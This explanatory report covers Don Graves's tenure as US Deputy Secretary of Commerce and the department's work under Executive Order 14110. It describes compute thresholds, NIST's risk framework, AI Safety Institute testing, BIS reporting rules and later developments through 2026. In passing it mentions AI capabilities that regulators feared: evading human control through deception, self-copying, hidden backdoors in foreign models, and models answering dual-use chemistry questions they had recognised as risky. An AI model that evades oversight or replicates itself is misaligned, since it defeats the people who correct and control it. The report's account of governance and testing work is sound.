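# Don Graves and the Commerce Department's Implementation of Executive Order 14110

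## Who is Don Graves, and what did the executive order ask of the Commerce Department?

Don Graves was the United States Deputy Secretary of Commerce, the department's second-ranking official, from May 2021 until January 2025. For nearly fifteen months of that time, the department was carrying out Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under the order, Commerce had to write technical guidance, collect reports from companies training the largest AI models, and advise Biden on the risks and benefits of publishing such models for anyone to download. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

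Most of the work went to three agencies in the department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles measurement and technical standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys the defense industry. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.

### The deputy secretary's office

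The deputy secretary of commerce stands in for the secretary when necessary and otherwise manages the department, including the weather service, the census, the patent office and the agencies that deal with AI. According to *Don Graves*, a Georgetown University fellowship profile, Graves was the department's chief operating officer and led its work on national security, industrial strategy and "place-based" economic development, meaning policy aimed at particular cities and regions.

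Two biographies of Graves give similar staff numbers for the Commerce Department but very different budgets. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Don Graves*, a speaker's profile, gives nearly 50,000 people and a budget of $160 billion. Highland Creek Advisors' *Don Graves*, from the firm Graves now runs, gives more than 46,000 employees and $11 billion. The larger budget probably includes the multi-year sums Congress approved for semiconductor plants and broadband networks, and the smaller one looks like a single year's ordinary funding.

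Before becoming deputy secretary of commerce, Graves worked in finance and economic development. According to the department's official biography, *Don Graves*, he oversaw a $4 billion small-business lending fund at the Treasury, led the Obama administration's recovery effort in Detroit, and was domestic and economic policy director for then-Vice President Biden. He later ran corporate responsibility at KeyBank and advised Biden's 2020 campaign. As deputy secretary, he also coordinated economic recovery in Puerto Rico for the president.

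Graves's work on technology is harder to establish. The Alliance's profile credits him with writing Commerce's first National Security Strategy, leading trade missions to Korea and Japan on semiconductors, AI and cybersecurity, and shaping the administration's agenda on emerging technologies. The same wording appears in Highland Creek Advisors' *Meet The Founder*, which suggests that the account is Graves's own.

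Biden addressed most of Commerce's tasks to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce. The 36-page official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), repeatedly directs "the Secretary of Commerce", sometimes "acting through" the head of a bureau, and contains no task for the deputy secretary. The department's seat on the new White House AI Council also belonged to the secretary or the secretary's designee.

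The bureau heads spoke publicly for their own portfolios. When Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce issued a press release with statements from Raimondo, Laurie Locascio of NIST, Alan Estevez of BIS, Alan Davidson of NTIA and Kathi Vidal of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), but none from Graves. A chief operating officer would influence such a project mostly through staffing, money and settling disputes between bureaus, and the public sees little of that work. Brian McGrail, a former senior adviser to Graves, is now policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, according to Lawfare's *Brian McGrail*, but an aide's later job is weak evidence of Graves's own views.

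### Graves since January 2025

Graves spent the spring of 2025 as a fellow at Georgetown, leading a discussion group called "Politics, Policy and the Realities of Trying to Deliver for the American People". That September, Graves founded Highland Creek Advisors, a strategy firm whose work includes emerging technologies. In the firm's launch statement, Graves said that "technology is moving faster" but did not mention AI (Highland Creek Advisors, 2025).

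The closest Graves came to a statement on AI policy was in March 2025, when he said he expected Commerce to keep its central place in technology policy under Trump, writing standards and entering into agreements, with a sharper focus on national security (Hughes, 2025, *US Commerce's role creating standards not going away, former Deputy Graves says*). His forecast doesn't indicate whether he welcomed the change of emphasis.

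A year later the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a civil rights organisation, scheduled a public conversation on responsible AI in financial regulation between Graves and Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises national banks. It was set for 1 April 2026, during the Alliance's third Responsible AI Symposium. There appears to be no published transcript.

### Which models the order covered

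The strictest parts of the order applied to what section 3(k) calls a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, and "dual-use" is an older term from export control for goods with both civilian and military applications. To fall under the definition in the Federal Register, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw text or images without human labels);
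- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Section 3(k) gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities against a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

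The definition covers a model even if safeguards added for users make it refuse dangerous requests. The words "could be easily modified" extend the definition to a model that is harmless as released but would become dangerous with a modest amount of further training.

This definition is hard to use as a legal trigger because it depends on capability. A developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, and the government wanted reports on planned training. So Biden told the secretary to write technical conditions, update them regularly, and use fixed computing thresholds in the meantime. The interim rule in section 4.2(b) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Neither threshold had a minimum parameter count.

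An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The figure is a total for the whole of training, so it measures an amount of work and not a speed. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the size:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments a language model trains on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) would therefore cross the threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26).

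A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, which had to be reported regardless of who used them. It applied to machines in a single data center, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of those chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. At about 40 per cent of peak speed, which is realistic in training, it would take about a month.

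Much smaller organisations could reach the biological threshold. A hundred chips at full speed could do 10^23 operations in the same eleven and a half days. The order does not explain why this threshold is lower, but the likely reason is that a specialised biology model can be worrying at a size that would be unremarkable in a chatbot.

Counting operations is practical because a company can calculate the number before training starts, but the count is only a proxy for danger. Better data and algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips lead more and more ordinary models to exceed it. The instruction to keep updating the conditions partly addressed these problems.

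### What Commerce had to do

The table lists the main tasks, with deadlines counted from 30 October 2023. Some sections of the order name only the secretary, so the department chose the bureau. The Department of Commerce immediately announced that BIS would handle the company reports.

| Section | Agency | Deadline | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | NIST | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Guidelines on generative AI, secure software development and red-teaming | Voluntary guidance |
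| 4.2(a)–(b) | BIS | 90 days (28 January 2024) | Reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters | Binding duty on companies |
| 4.2(c)–(d) | Secretary of Commerce | 90 and 180 days (28 January and 27 April 2024) | Proposed rules for cloud providers on foreign customers who train large models, and on identity checks by foreign resellers | Binding duty, once final |
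| 4.4(b)(ii) | NIST | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | Voluntary guidance |
| 4.5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | 240 days (26 June 2024) | Report on labelling, detecting and tracing AI-generated content | Advice to the White House, with guidance to follow |
| 4.6 | NTIA | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Public consultation and report on models with widely available weights | Advice to the president |
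| 5.2(c) | USPTO | 120 and 270 days (27 February and 26 July 2024) | Guidance on AI and inventorship, then on other patent questions | Guidance for examiners and applicants |
| 9(b) | NIST | 365 days (29 October 2024) | Guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what shared data reveals about individuals | Guidance for federal agencies |
| 11(b) | Secretary of Commerce | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Plan for work with other countries on AI standards | Government plan |

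In the first row, red-teaming means structured testing for flaws and dangerous capabilities in an AI system. In the NTIA row, weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

Only the two items from section 4.2 in the table would have put new legal duties on AI developers and cloud companies. But guidance and obligation were less separate than the table suggests. Developers had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, so a voluntary document would have set the terms of a compulsory report. The reports were due six months before the guidance, so in the meantime Biden asked for the results of any relevant tests companies had already run.

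The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide of January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI, was also moving towards mandatory use. Under Section 4.3, the Department of Homeland Security had to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Other officials then had to take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Section 10.1 drew on the framework for minimum practices that federal agencies would have to follow.

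### Why the order needed older laws behind it

A president can tell executive departments how to use the powers they already have, but generally needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies, because Congress makes the law. The classic case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* from 1952. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman that power.

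Biden's lawyers therefore tied each binding part of the order to an existing statute. The company reports were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government, among other things, require companies to supply information on the industrial base for national defense. The cloud rules were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate certain dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Biden relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

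The other items in the table needed no such backing because they bound only officials. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classifies the order as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. Under the usual limits in Section 13 of the Federal Register text, agencies had to act within existing law and available funding, and the order gave nobody a right to sue over it, so a company or campaign group could not go to court merely because Commerce had missed a deadline.

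### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and many other orders on inauguration day. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which made the revocations, he accused the previous administration of embedding "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" across the government. He later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. On 17 March 2025, he formally reported the end of Executive Order 14110 to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), citing the two laws on national emergencies, presumably because the order's cloud provisions had used emergency powers.

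Once Trump revoked the order, Commerce no longer had to finish outstanding tasks, update its thresholds or send the president follow-up reports, and the White House AI Council lost its legal basis. Unfinished regulations were the most vulnerable. A final regulation stays in force until an agency repeals it, normally after public notice and comment, but a proposed one has no legal effect, and a new administration can decline to finalize it. BIS had only proposed its reporting rule when Trump took office.

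The statutes did not change, so a future president, or Trump himself, could use the Defense Production Act to ask AI companies for information again. The documents Commerce had already published also remained, although in a further order three days later Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The AI Risk Management Framework was older than Biden's order and had never depended on it.

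The order did not create the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested advanced models. The Biden administration announced it separately in November 2023. On 3 June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). According to FedScoop, the department indicated that much of the work would continue, including evaluating AI that might threaten national security.

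## What did Graves say about managing AI risk, and what did the AI Safety Institute do?

Graves spoke about AI risk at two public events, in April 2022 and January 2023, and probably at a third in November 2023. He first discussed discrimination in lending and medicine, and later whether businesses would use voluntary guidance. The November remarks were about the new AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models but could not require companies to cooperate.

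### Bias in credit and health care

In April 2022, Graves spoke at a symposium on AI and the economy that Commerce held with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and FinRegLab, a research group on financial technology. In his prepared text, *Remarks by U.S. Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, he treated AI risk mainly as an economic equity issue. He pointed to sessions on bias in lenders' consumer credit models and on medical-imaging AI that could harm people of color.

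A model can discriminate without anyone intending it. If a lender trains one on its past decisions, the model can pick up any unfairness in those decisions. An imaging model trained on few patients from one group may miss disease in that group more often.

Graves's main figure was a Kellogg Foundation estimate that the US economy could be $8 trillion larger by 2050 without racial disparities in health, education, incarceration and employment. The estimate covers the cost of inequality in general, and AI's share of it is unknown. Graves did not describe a particular faulty system. He looked to NIST for a remedy. Congress had told the agency to write a risk management framework, and he wanted the framework to apply before, during and after a product's introduction to the market.

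### How the AI Risk Management Framework works

NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023. It divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A bank applying them to a credit model might proceed like this:

- **Govern:** the bank decides who is responsible for the model and who has authority to stop using it.
- **Map:** staff write down the model's purpose, its data and the people its mistakes could hurt.
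- **Measure:** they test it, for example by comparing approval rates for applicants from different groups with similar finances.
- **Manage:** the bank fixes, restricts or withdraws the model if necessary, and keeps checking it after launch.

The tests might show that the model approves 60 per cent of applicants in one group and 45 per cent of similar applicants in another. Anti-discrimination law may apply to that gap, but the framework sets no figure at which the bank must stop. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two banks could follow every step and make opposite decisions.

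At the launch, Graves said the framework's "true value will depend upon its actual use" and on whether it changed processes and culture (Graves, 2023, *Remarks by Hon. Don Graves, Deputy Secretary, US Department of Commerce*). He asked whether smaller companies could apply it and what they would find hardest, and whether senior executives would use it as well as technical staff. He also asked whether it would help American companies do business in the European Union and whether other standards and guidelines would incorporate it. The "key question", he said, was whether it would lead to more trustworthy and responsible AI.

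Nearly four years later, the framework's clearest influence has been on other rules and guidelines. Biden's order drew on it in provisions on critical infrastructure and on federal agencies' own use of AI. Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed AI laws that let a company cite the framework, or NIST's companion guide on generative AI, in its defense. NIST (2026) still listed the framework among its AI work in January 2026, although Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

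There is much less evidence on small firms. A large bank can give the four functions to a compliance department, but a ten-person company has to take engineers off other work to carry them out. NIST doesn't appear to have published figures on how many small companies do so. In late 2023, a NIST speaker called the framework's reception "tremendous" but gave no numbers.

It is even harder to establish whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy. Adoption figures wouldn't show this, because a company can complete the paperwork without changing its product. A good study would compare error rates, bias or incidents at similar organisations that do and don't use the framework. Graves endorsed NIST's pledge to develop such measures with others and share the results, but no such comparison seems to have followed.

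### The remarks of November 2023

The AI Safety Institute held its first workshop on 17 November 2023 in the Commerce Department's auditorium. NIST (2023) published a set of opening remarks without naming the speaker, who was probably Graves. The agenda, NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023), lists him first under "Opening Remarks", ahead of Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, and two NIST advisers, Elham Tabassi and Jake Taylor. The speaker welcomed people to "the Commerce Building" and described Raimondo's recent travels, as Graves, her deputy, might. A second unsigned text from the workshop, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop*, refers to NIST as "we", so its speaker was more likely one of the other three. However, Locascio was also an under secretary of commerce and could have given either speech.

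Graves said the administration's approach combined "ambitious voluntary measures" with "sophisticated standards and evaluation capabilities". The voluntary measures included commitments by companies and agreements with other countries. He said a new consortium would help write guidelines and develop the science of measuring AI, and that its work would be "open and transparent".

Much of this passage closely follows NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice published in the Federal Register two weeks earlier. So even if Graves gave the speech, it is better evidence of the department's position than of his own thinking. The January questions sound more personal and more doubtful about what voluntary guidance could achieve.

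### The institute and its consortium

Raimondo announced the institute on 1 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for safety and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places for researchers to test systems. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* reports that Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director and Tabassi chief technology officer in early 2024.

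The institute's initial budget was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its own institute.

By May 2024 the institute had a strategy to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support other institutions working in the field. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* noted that nobody had standard measures for the most advanced AI and that methods of testing it were immature. The institute therefore had to develop its tests while using them.

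The consortium was meant to supply some of the missing expertise. It launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments, according to NIST. By October it had about 280.

To join, an organisation sent NIST a letter of interest describing its intended role, its expertise, and any products, data or models it would bring. NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Members then normally signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. NIST expected them to contribute technical knowledge in fields such as red-teaming, fairness or workforce skills, or to provide models, infrastructure or space for researchers. Membership did not certify that a company's models were safe or oblige the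 company to submit them for testing.

The institute needed separate agreements to test companies' models, and it signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. By late October, it had completed its first pre-deployment test, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

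### What a test involved

One of these early tests was the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. The US and British institutes examined the model before its release, comparing it with earlier models on cybersecurity, biology and software development. For part of the cybersecurity work, the US institute gave o1 a set of 40 publicly available hacking challenges. The model solved 18 (45 per cent), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent).

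The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The score of 18 out of 40 is closer to a minimum than a maximum, since better software tools or more attempts might have raised it. However, public challenges can inflate the score of a model that was trained on their solutions. The score also cannot be converted into a probability of a real attack. The test was most useful for comparing the model with earlier ones, and today's models are far more capable.

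### The institute's national security role

In October 2024, Biden gave the institute a larger role in national security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers on voluntary testing before and after release. The institute would lead unclassified tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting autonomously. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would run classified cyber tests.

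Within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, the institute was to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models (the most advanced of their time) before release. It would share its findings with the developers and the president's national security adviser. It was also to report to the president by 21 July 2025, and at least once a year after that, on the test results, how well any fixes worked and the quality of the testing methods. Both deadlines fell after Biden left office.

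The memorandum gave the institute status inside the government but no new power over companies. The institute's duty to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

### Was voluntary testing enough?

A developer could refuse to hand over a model, hand it over too late for serious testing, or release it against the institute's advice. Biden's order required some companies to report their own test results, but under a separate program run by a different bureau.

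Companies have cooperated more than this weakness might suggest. In May 2026 the institute's successor added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. A company might be more guarded with an agency that could punish it for the results.

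But the number of evaluations measures access to models, not how much the tests influenced developers. NIST announced the total without saying how often a developer had delayed or changed a model because of a test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. That claim overlooks the government's own tests, though it is fairer as a description of what the public can check.

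The institute was also limited by its budget. Ten million dollars had to pay for computing, guidance on many subjects, and specialists whom AI companies could also hire. Consortium members brought their own staff and equipment, and other agencies handled classified work. This helped with shared research but didn't give the government many evaluators of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says no existing federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth, and proposes a new laboratory sponsored by Commerce.

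The consortium also let AI companies help write guidance for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all joined, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Consortium News*. Raimondo argued that government lacked the knowledge to work alone. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," she said at the British summit, Rappler reported. Universities and civil society groups were members too, though a large company can usually spare more people for working groups than a charity can.

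In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Those records would have helped outsiders judge whether companies had too much influence. The lack of disclosure doesn't prove that companies controlled the guidance, but it falls well short of the promise of openness made at the November workshop.

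Other critics thought the institute did too much. When Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its replacement in June 2025, he said its standards would no longer limit innovators. Graves had made the opposite case in January 2023, when he said the framework should speed up innovation while protecting civil rights. Kelly likewise called safety essential to technological breakthroughs. Legally, Lutnick's charge was weak, because the institute's guidance was voluntary and it could not block a release. Voluntary guidance can still become a burden if customers, courts or other regulators start to expect companies to follow it, and the order had begun to move some of NIST's work in that direction.

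### From safety institute to CAISI

Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some safety advocates supported its new priorities. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the focus on evaluations and security vulnerabilities and said Congress's challenge was to give the center enough "resources and authority". A year later, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

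In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the center still deals with ordinary commercial AI.

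The table compares the institute's duties under Biden's memorandum with those listed on the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with developers | Main government contact; voluntary testing | Main government contact; voluntary agreements |
| Dangerous capabilities named | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomous behavior | Cyber, biological, chemical |
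| Individual rights | Privacy, discrimination and free expression, where appropriate | Not listed |
| Foreign AI | No specific duty to assess foreign models | Assess rivals' systems, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied institutes, under the institute's own strategy | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance in standards |

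The center still tests AI models, but its listed duties no longer mention discrimination, a concern Graves raised in 2022. Competition with China is now central to its work. The center evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the center. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A high score isn't necessarily good for safety, because the same useful knowledge could help someone do harm. More worrying, models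 usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

On 24 November the center asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI beyond what they could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) set a comment deadline of 22 February 2027. Uplift is closer to the danger officials care about than a model's exam score, because a model may know a great deal that a novice cannot use or could easily find elsewhere.

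The consortium has changed more than the center. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, invited new members and focused it more on innovation and the adoption of American AI. Six groups now work on draft standards for testing, labelling AI risks, evaluation methods, weaknesses of generative AI, documentation, and chemical and biological security. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August.

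Members also face tight limits on what they can say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives them one approved statement about their participation and adds that "any further public statements should not be made". They may repost NIST's announcements but must send opinion articles to the agency for clearance. Some control over publicity is reasonable, since a company could otherwise advertise membership as a government endorsement, but these rules go further and make it difficult for a member to criticise the consortium's work in public.

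Commerce may also have to share its role in setting safety standards. In October 2026 the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

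## What would AI developers have had to report, and how did Graves explain Commerce's security role?

Companies training the largest AI models would have had to tell Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every three months about their training plans, security, and safety tests. BIS ran one mandatory survey in 2024 and proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but never finalized it. Graves often spoke about technology and national security in those years, mostly about export controls, but he does not appear to have discussed the reporting rule in public.

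### The first requests

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, BIS sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo had told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act in this way, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

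The Commerce Department said that by late October, companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they owned. It did not name the companies or describe the results. The Act generally bars the government from publishing what companies submit, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the information was.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

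The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), on 9 September 2024 and took public comments until 11 October. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers were covered too. Any of them would have had to notify BIS if they were conducting a training run above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations or acquiring a computing cluster above its threshold of 10^20 operations a second, or if they planned to do either within six months.

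BIS raised the minimum networking speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, so the rule would have left out some clusters with slower connections. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models, which had a lower threshold.

BIS also set some rules for counting operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counted as two operations, as is standard in the industry. Companies had to calculate a cluster's speed "without sparsity", so they could not use the higher figures that chipmakers quote for calculations that skip zeros. Training included later stages such as fine-tuning, but BIS did not say whether a company should add the operations from separate stages together. A developer could have argued that two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model each fell below the threshold.

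The first notification was only an email. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, on the following timetable.

| What the company had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of current activity and plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days after BIS pointed out the gap |
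| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, unless BIS granted an extension |
| Confirm that it had nothing new to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

The questions had to cover four subjects:

- **Training:** current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and cyber security around them.
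- **Red-team results:** how the model performed in relevant tests, and what the company had done to fix problems.
- **Other risks:** anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about national security.

BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, copy itself, or help non-state actors obtain biological weapons. But the rule didn't require companies to run such tests, and it set no standard that a model had to pass. It also didn't let BIS stop a training run or a release.

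BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. An estimate of zero is hard to reconcile with Commerce's statement the following month that companies had reported large clusters, unless those clusters fell below the threshold. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

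The proposal set no penalties, and the word "Penalties" appears only in a list of subjects the regulation touches on. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply.

### Could a company finish training before it had to report?

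A cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If a company had planned in March to start the slower run on 1 May, it would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, before training began. But if it had decided on 20 April, its next notification wouldn't have been due until 15 July, more than six weeks after the run ended. Its answers to BIS's questions might not have arrived until mid-August, when the model could already have been on sale.

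Companies usually plan their largest runs much further ahead, and the cluster's owner would have had to report the cluster itself, so BIS would rarely have been completely surprised. Still, the rule was better suited to tracking the industry than to catching a dangerous model in time. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, which would have lengthened the longest possible gap from about three months to six.

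### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

BIS relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president require information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the law. The section specifically covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

BIS connected AI to defense by pointing out that manufacturers already used it in aircraft, missile launchers, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The government therefore needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. It also needed to know what the models could do in an enemy's hands, so that the defense industry could prepare.

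Several prominent Republicans called this an unlawful use of the Act after Biden signed the order. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made a similar argument in its comment on the rule, describing the Act as an emergency law that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes only loosely connected to defense production. As early as 1992, President George H.W. Bush warned that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

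The rule was also unusual because it had no end date. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a 1994 study of AI. Under the new rule, they could have kept asking questions indefinitely and changed them as the technology changed.

Bullock thought the legal objections were weak, whatever the merits of the policy. The Act doesn't require surveys to end, and it defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as getting natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies.

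Those precedents involved different powers in the Act. They show that the law reaches well beyond weapons factories, but not that section 705 permits permanent reporting. BIS had a better argument in the wording of the section itself. That argument would have been strongest for questions about which models the military could buy and how secure they were, and weaker for open-ended questions about safety.

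The companies most likely to have standing to sue showed little interest in suing. Anthropic wanted less frequent reports, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of its data. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and a rule would have required their competitors to report too.

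### What happened to the rule after January 2025

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course. Trump then revoked the order that had called for the rule, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. Its *News and Updates* page lists none among the announcements from July 2025 to November 2026. The quarterly duty therefore never took effect, and the dispute over section 705 was never tested in court.

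### Graves's case for technology controls

Graves started from the premise that rivals, above all China, could use American inventions against the United States. On 31 January 2023, he told the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, that the country was in a "high-stakes technology competition with authoritarian adversaries" (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the Information Technology*). He grouped AI with chips and quantum computing as technologies that would drive economic growth and military modernisation. Export controls were one way to protect the American lead, alongside public investment at home and cooperation with allies.

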